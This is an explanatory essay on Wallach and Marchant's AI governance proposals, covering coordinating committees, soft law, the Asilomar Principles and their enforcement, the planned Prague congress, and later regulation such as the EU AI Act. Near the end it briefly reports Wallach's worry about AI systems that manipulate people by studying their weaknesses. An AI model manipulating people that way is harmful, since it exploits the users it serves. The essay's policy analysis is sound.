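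The Collingridge dilemma comes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to regulate early in its development, when people know little about how it will affect society. By the time its effects are clear, people depend on it so heavily that it is very hard to change. Wallach's example is social media, which had become part of daily life before most people realised how others could use it to undermine democracy. The pacing problem makes the dilemma worse, because when a technology spreads quickly, regulators have less time between understanding it and losing the ability to change it.

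### The issues manager

Wallach recalled that he and Marchant had been lamenting all this for years until one day, over coffee, they asked themselves what they would propose if they had some influence. Their answer was the governance coordinating committee, which Wallach called an "issues manager" on his Asilomar slides. Each emerging technology would have its own committee. Wallach and Marchant compare it to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument.

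*Coordinating Technology Governance*, a summer 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology, gives their fullest account of the committee's work. The committee would gather information about every law, standard and voluntary scheme covering its technology, and look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would bring companies, regulators, campaigners and researchers together to deal with the gaps, and tell journalists and the public which dangers were close and which were speculative. It might also try to influence the pace of development by encouraging research funding for a promising field or flagging problems that society should deal with before products go on sale.

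Nanotechnology shows why they thought this work was necessary. It had more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, along with several federal agencies, standards bodies and research centres, and nobody coordinated them. For drones, the likely problem was a gap in oversight. A committee could identify the privacy and surveillance concerns that the Federal Aviation Administration would not address, then work with industry, legislatures and advocacy groups on how to manage and pay for the missing oversight.

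The committee would work mainly through advice and influence, without taking over the powers of existing regulators. At Asilomar, Wallach described it as "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". In later accounts, he said the committee would look first for a technical solution, then for something companies could do themselves, then for soft law, and would turn to hard law only where these fell short. He likes soft law because anyone can propose it and people can drop it when the technology changes. He also accepts its drawbacks: rival versions compete, and there is seldom a way to punish violations.

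### How it would handle an unsafe home robot

Wallach and colleagues mention a robot for the elderly and homebound that might never encounter an actual user during development. Suppose a robot like this goes on sale and sometimes knocks over people who use walking frames.

The committee's staff would first find out whether anyone was already dealing with the falls. If not, they would ask whether engineers could make the robot recognise a walking frame and stop in time, and what this would cost. Marchant and Wallach warn that engineers often propose gadgets that nobody can build with existing tools. If no one had properly studied whether a fix was feasible, the committee would say so.

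If better sensors solved only part of the problem, the committee would turn to the manufacturer. Marchant and Wallach want companies to set up technology review boards, which would consider worst cases and legal responsibility before a product goes on sale and monitor it afterwards. Reports from such boards are easily overlooked, so an AI ethics officer would have the power to take concerns to the directors. A review board might well have asked why nobody had tested the robot with frail people. Companies often test a few situations, release the product and wait for complaints. Marchant and Wallach point out that this makes customers research subjects without the informed consent researchers must obtain.

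One careful manufacturer can't make its competitors' robots safe, but soft law could help. An industry standard could require trials with frail users, and an independent body could certify the robots that passed. A robot that learns in the home would be harder to certify, because each new task can change its behaviour, and few companies can afford to keep retesting it.

If manufacturers ignored the standard and people kept falling, the committee would ask the legislature for a binding law. It could do so as soon as it judged the alternatives impossible or insufficient, without waiting for every softer measure to fail.

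Wallach was still arguing for this approach in May 2017, at a conference in Phoenix. According to *5th Annual Governance of Emerging Technologies Conference*, a summary by the law student James, he described the AI field as "one of anxiety, shaped by a concentrated set of personalities and private actors". He named seven big issues: cybersecurity and cyberwarfare, malicious users, algorithmic bias, transparency, technological unemployment, lethal autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Superintelligence had filled half of the Saturday at Asilomar, but here it was one issue of seven. He again preferred soft governance.

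### Money and authority

Marchant and Wallach ended their 2013 slides with a list of unsolved problems, including legitimacy, funding and accountability, and the questions "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?" Wallach's Asilomar slides have no such list, though he may have raised the problems aloud.

The 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology offers several options for funding the committee. A legislature or a private foundation could pay for it, or government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute. Marchant and Wallach thought that industry money alone would probably be a mistake. The closest precedent for their committee, the International Council on Nanotechnology, had been funded mainly by a $50,000 annual fee from each industry member, and some campaign groups were reluctant to take part as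 a result.

Giving a committee authority is harder, because it needs credibility to have influence and gains credibility partly by having influence. Marchant and Wallach admitted this circularity and hoped that respected people, such as retired leaders from industry, government, the military or academia, would found one. They left open whether it should be public or private and to whom it should answer. Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), a review of *A Dangerous Master*, praised how Wallach framed the major questions but had the subheading "Many Questions, Few Clear Answers".

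### Would it favour industry?

A committee told to avoid regulation is likely to please the companies it watches. Jennifer Kuzma, a professor at North Carolina State University who had helped to propose a coordinating body in 2011, raised a related objection in Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2015). She agreed that somebody should coordinate, but did not see what a committee without legal powers could add to the existing think-tanks and advisory groups, and said it needed "sharp political teeth". She wanted the White House science office to take the lead, with a citizens' group holding as much power as the government agencies and the organised stakeholders. She saw a deeper problem in that technology developers who could fund political campaigns held most of the power.

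Marchant and Wallach had answered part of this in advance. They conceded that soft law gives the public fewer chances to take part than formal regulation does. But they expected the committee to bargain. It could warn an industry to regulate itself, or the committee would propose more bureaucratic and less flexible laws. Legislators would take those proposals seriously, knowing the committee had looked for other remedies first. At Carnegie Council in 2018, Wallach said self-governance must not be lip service and asked "how could we hold the corporations' feet to the fire?" When an audience member worried that corporations would end up writing the rules, he shared the concern and admitted he had no easy solution.

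The warning works only if companies believe that a legislature might act, and Kuzma's point about campaign money gives them reason to doubt it. The Collingridge dilemma is also a reason not to leave hard law until last, because by then the technology may be entrenched and its makers rich. According to James, Russell made a similar point at the Phoenix conference, saying that people could have avoided relying on fossil fuels when the car was new, but that vested interests now stood in the way.

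Marchant and Wallach's best answer is to start early. They proposed AI and synthetic biology for the first committees because neither field yet had many rules or fixed political camps. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 report that no country had set up such a committee.

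## The Asilomar Principles and Wallach's view of governance, 2017 to 2026

While Wallach and Marchant were looking for somebody to set up their committee, FLI used the Asilomar meeting to produce a simpler piece of soft law, a list of 23 principles for AI research and use. The list was open for anyone to sign but was not binding. It left open how to get companies and governments to act on such principles, and Wallach spent much of the following years on that problem.

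### How FLI arrived at 23 principles

The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, cut the list down to a draft, surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily in response.

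At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the new draft. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all attendees which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) arranges them in three groups:

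- Research Issues (1 to 5) covers how to fund and conduct research. Race Avoidance, for example, asks teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards.
- Ethics and Values (6 to 18) is the longest group. It includes privacy, sharing the wealth that AI creates, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Longer-term Issues (19 to 23) is about advanced AI. Recursive Self-Improvement calls for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, and Common Good would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

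A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that people can read in different ways. Two signatories, for example, read the Capability Caution principle differently. It is that we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed because he disliked any unjustified assumptions. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and to prepare for that.

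The longer-term principles also rarely identify who should act. For example, risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts", but the principles don't specify whether companies, governments or researchers should do the planning.

FLI counts 5,720 signatures, but it is not clear whether Wallach's is one of them. He was at the meeting and could have joined a breakout group and answered the survey, but in its account of the drafting FLI does not name the groups' members or say how anyone voted. Up to a tenth of the participants may have opposed any given principle, so his attendance is not evidence that he endorsed them all or wrote any of them. Other people's roles are easier to establish. Francesca Rossi and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who sat on the ethics panel with him, both signed the principles and discussed individual ones with FLI. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's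 *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, its director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the centre's researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree them".

### "A core Asilomar principle"

The Hastings report mentions the principles in two places. One is the unsigned introduction to the chapter on machine ethics and value alignment, where Wallach and colleagues quote Value Alignment and call it "a core Asilomar principle". Under this principle, designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values throughout their operation. Wallach and colleagues then repeat his point that few people in AI knew about machine ethics when the term was first proposed.

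In this principle, the term has its broad sense and refers to the problem rather than to Russell's proposed solution. A designer could therefore satisfy the principle by building a machine that does its own moral reasoning, as machine ethicists wanted, but none of the 23 principles calls for such a machine.

The next principle, Human Values, would have suited the ethicists at the Hastings workshops better. It calls for systems compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity", the kind of language they had found missing from talk of preferences and utility functions. Wallach and colleagues do not discuss this principle. Rossi told FLI that Value Alignment was the principle closest to her heart, but that it was too narrow because it should also cover systems that advise a human who makes the final decision.

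### Marchant on lists of principles

Gary Marchant discussed the principles in an essay he wrote alone for the same report, so its judgements are not necessarily Wallach's. He began with a tweet from November 2017 in which Elon Musk, whose donation had helped pay for the workshops, said that governments should regulate AI as they do food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant argued that AI cuts across too many industries and agencies, and changes too fast, to be regulated this way. He added that no existing agency was responsible for some of its dangers, such as biased algorithms. He predicted no comprehensive regulation "for some time", unless a disaster provoked a hasty law. The European Union adopted its AI Act about six years later.

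In the meantime, Marchant expected soft law, in which he included the Asilomar Principles, to fill most of the gap. He compared the principles with the voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that scientists agreed on at the same conference centre in 1975. The comparison is a little generous to the 2017 list, because the US National Institutes of Health turned the 1975 recommendations into detailed guidelines within about a year and made them a condition of its research grants.

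He saw three main weaknesses in the existing soft law for AI. Most of it was too general, although he thought some vagueness was unavoidable while the technology was changing so quickly. Nobody could enforce it directly, which he called its "Achilles' heel". There was also so much of it that a developer could hardly tell where the lists overlapped or contradicted one another. IEEE, the Partnership on AI, Google, Microsoft and IBM had all published principles or guidelines by then.

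Marchant also warned that organisations sometimes use soft law for "whitewashing", to make it look as if they are dealing with a problem. One of his own examples, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, raises that suspicion, though he doesn't make the connection. The council recognised its members' "responsibility and opportunity" to avoid foreseeable misuse of AI, and the quoted phrase also appears in the Asilomar principle on responsibility. In the same document, the council promoted voluntary, "industry-led" standards.

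In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". FLI had not presented the list as a set of rules. That is a fair answer to the complaint about enforcement, but it means somebody else has to write the rules.

Wallach also worried about the number of lists, though less so. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he counted more than 53 lists of AI principles and feared "a cacophony of competing soft law recommendations". But he saw the competition as an experiment from which the best practices would emerge over time, and he doubted that full consensus was necessary.

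Marchant thought that soft law can gradually "harden" into regulation, and suggested that this might already be happening in California. On 7 September 2018 the state adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which expressed support for the Asilomar Principles. Marchant called the resolution legislation, but it is weak evidence of hardening because a concurrent resolution records the legislature's opinion and places no obligations on companies. The principles did keep some standing in Sacramento. The introduced text of a 2023 resolution, available on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, recites them again.

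### How to enforce Failure Transparency

In their joint paper in the Hastings report, Wallach and Marchant gave a more practical answer to the enforcement problem, proposing that organisations that already have some power over developers use it to make them follow soft law. They did not apply this to the Asilomar Principles, but the Failure Transparency principle is a good test. It reads in full, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."

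Suppose a hospital uses a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and he dies. The principle doesn't specify what records the developer must keep. Somebody has to turn it into a requirement that an outsider can check, such as storing each patient's data, the resulting ranking and the version of the software that produced it. One of the IEEE standards on Marchant's list, on the transparency of autonomous systems, was meant to provide requirements of this kind.

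Insurers could then refuse to cover a developer that kept no such records. Wallach and Marchant point out that liability insurers became more cautious after enormous asbestos losses, and that some began to require nanotechnology companies to run risk-management programmes. An insurer would want the triage records anyway, to decide whether to pay a claim. Hospitals could apply similar pressure by buying only certified systems, much as governments and large companies require suppliers to meet international quality standards.

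Journals could refuse to publish research on the triage system unless its developers had followed the standard, and funding agencies could make compliance a condition of their grants. Both measures would reach university researchers before a product exists. They would have little effect on a company that doesn't publish or apply for grants.

If the man's family sued, a court could use the standard to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Wallach and Marchant describe a private standard as both a shield and a sword. A developer that had kept the records could cite the standard in its defence, and the family could cite it against one that had not. A court would give more weight to a better-known standard, so it would probably give little to one list among more than fifty.

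The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a more direct power. It can act against "deceptive and unfair" business practices, and for decades it has used this power against companies that break their public promises, for instance about privacy. If the developer had publicly committed to the standard and then kept no records, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers. That argument wouldn't work against a company that had made no promise. Wallach and Marchant would have the governance coordinating committee persuade companies to sign a common code, knowing that the FTC could hold them to it, but a careless developer has good reason not to sign.

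Even a developer that met the standard might be unable to explain the death. Its records would show what the system did with the man's data, but Wallach and Marchant warn that if the system relied on deep learning, there may be no way to work out afterwards what went wrong. Insurers and courts can punish a company for failing to keep records, but they can't make an opaque system explainable. That leaves the question of whether anyone should use such a system for that purpose at all, and Wallach wanted an international meeting to decide questions of this kind.

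### The congress planned for Prague

Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who took part in all three Hastings workshops, had started a project in 2016 to build international institutions for governing AI. A year later the project proposed an International Congress for the Governance of AI. At the third workshop, in spring 2018, Wallach suggested holding it in 2020 or 2021. The other participants all said this was too slow and that the congress should meet within a year if possible.

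About 70 representatives of companies, governance bodies and other organisations attended a planning meeting in New York on 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, and endorsed November 2019 as the date for the congress. According to Wallach and colleagues, the attendees also wanted the congress to work towards an international body to oversee AI. Wallach and Marchant proposed that the congress start with bias and transparency. Delegates would draft preliminary guidelines on how to test opaque systems and where nobody should use them, and revise the guidelines after a few years.

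By November 2019 the congress had been postponed to 16 to 18 April 2020, in Prague. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that his main goal was to include people whom other initiatives had left out. He wanted a strong Chinese presence, noting that China had not helped to write the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He also wanted delegates from poorer countries that AI would affect but that had little say in its development. Six workshops of a dozen or more experts would first identify the most promising mechanisms, and the congress would end with votes to see whether there was "overwhelming consensus" for any of them.

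The interviewer asked why a country would share its best practices if this helped its rivals catch up. Wallach admitted that relations between the United States and China could improve or worsen. He favoured competition but thought that without some coordination on emerging technologies "we're all damned". He didn't mind which mechanism the delegates chose, as long as people trusted it.

The congress did not meet in Prague that April, because the Covid-19 pandemic had made large international gatherings impossible. The workshop participants had warned against delay, and a congress in November 2019 would have taken place before the pandemic. There is no sign that the planned votes took place. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, which together cover part of what Wallach had wanted.

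### AI ethics and longtermism

Wallach and Kaspersen later worked together at Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, where their joint essays were more critical of voluntary principles. In *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021), they argued that companies, governments and non-profit organisations had produced many principles, but that few had made any real difference. This went further than Wallach's remarks in 2019, when he still expected good practice to emerge from the competition.

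Kaspersen and Wallach next criticized longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the title of a 2022 essay, they called it an "ethical Trojan horse." They worried that concern for vast numbers of possible future people can become an excuse for neglecting people whom technology is harming now.

Longtermists reply that the two concerns mostly call for the same actions. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that many ways of protecting future generations, such as preventing pandemics, are also good for people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the stronger case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving any special weight to the far future.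 This is a good answer if the danger is likely enough and close enough, but Wallach had doubted this about superintelligence all along.

His own proposals became firmer. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), which Carnegie Council published with IEEE, called for a neutral technical organisation to assess which standards were most widely accepted, and for a global observatory to keep policymakers informed. It also called for a body with limited enforcement powers, whereas the governance coordinating committee was supposed to work mainly through advice and influence.

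None of this amounts to a break with FLI. Criticism of longtermism applies to FLI only as far as its priorities depend on the far future, and in 2019 Wallach spoke warmly of the institute, saying that cooperation was "central to the whole FLI approach". His own concerns were more immediate, however. In the same interview he calculated that replacing America's 1.7 million long-haul truck drivers over ten years would put 14,000 of them out of work every month, and he worried about AI systems that manipulate people by studying their weaknesses.

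The 2017 Asilomar Principles allowed for developing superintelligence under certain conditions. In 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Superintelligence is now even more central to FLI's work than it was at the Puerto Rico conference. But FLI also moved closer to Wallach's views in March 2026, when it published a Pro-Human AI Declaration that opposes replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

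### AGI as a matter for governments

Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that AGI was "still so highly speculative" that it was not really an issue for governments, except as a question of research funding. He said governments might also watch for thresholds that bring AGI closer, but he thought researchers outside government were already doing this well enough. But in his talks he often showed a slide of two robots kneeling over a human corpse, to make the point that humanity might be inventing itself out of existence. His interviewer objected that governments would surely take an interest in anything more powerful than the human species. Wallach answered that governments were pursuing lethal autonomous weapons even though most of the world already considered them a bad idea.

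Governments have since taken up the issue he thought they could leave alone. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies voluntarily promised governments not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below an agreed threshold. The EU's AI Act is binding, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of human control. Wallach was wrong about how soon governments would need to act. He was more accurate in expecting that institutions built for present-day AI could later deal with more advanced systems, since the same act also covers software that screens job applicants.
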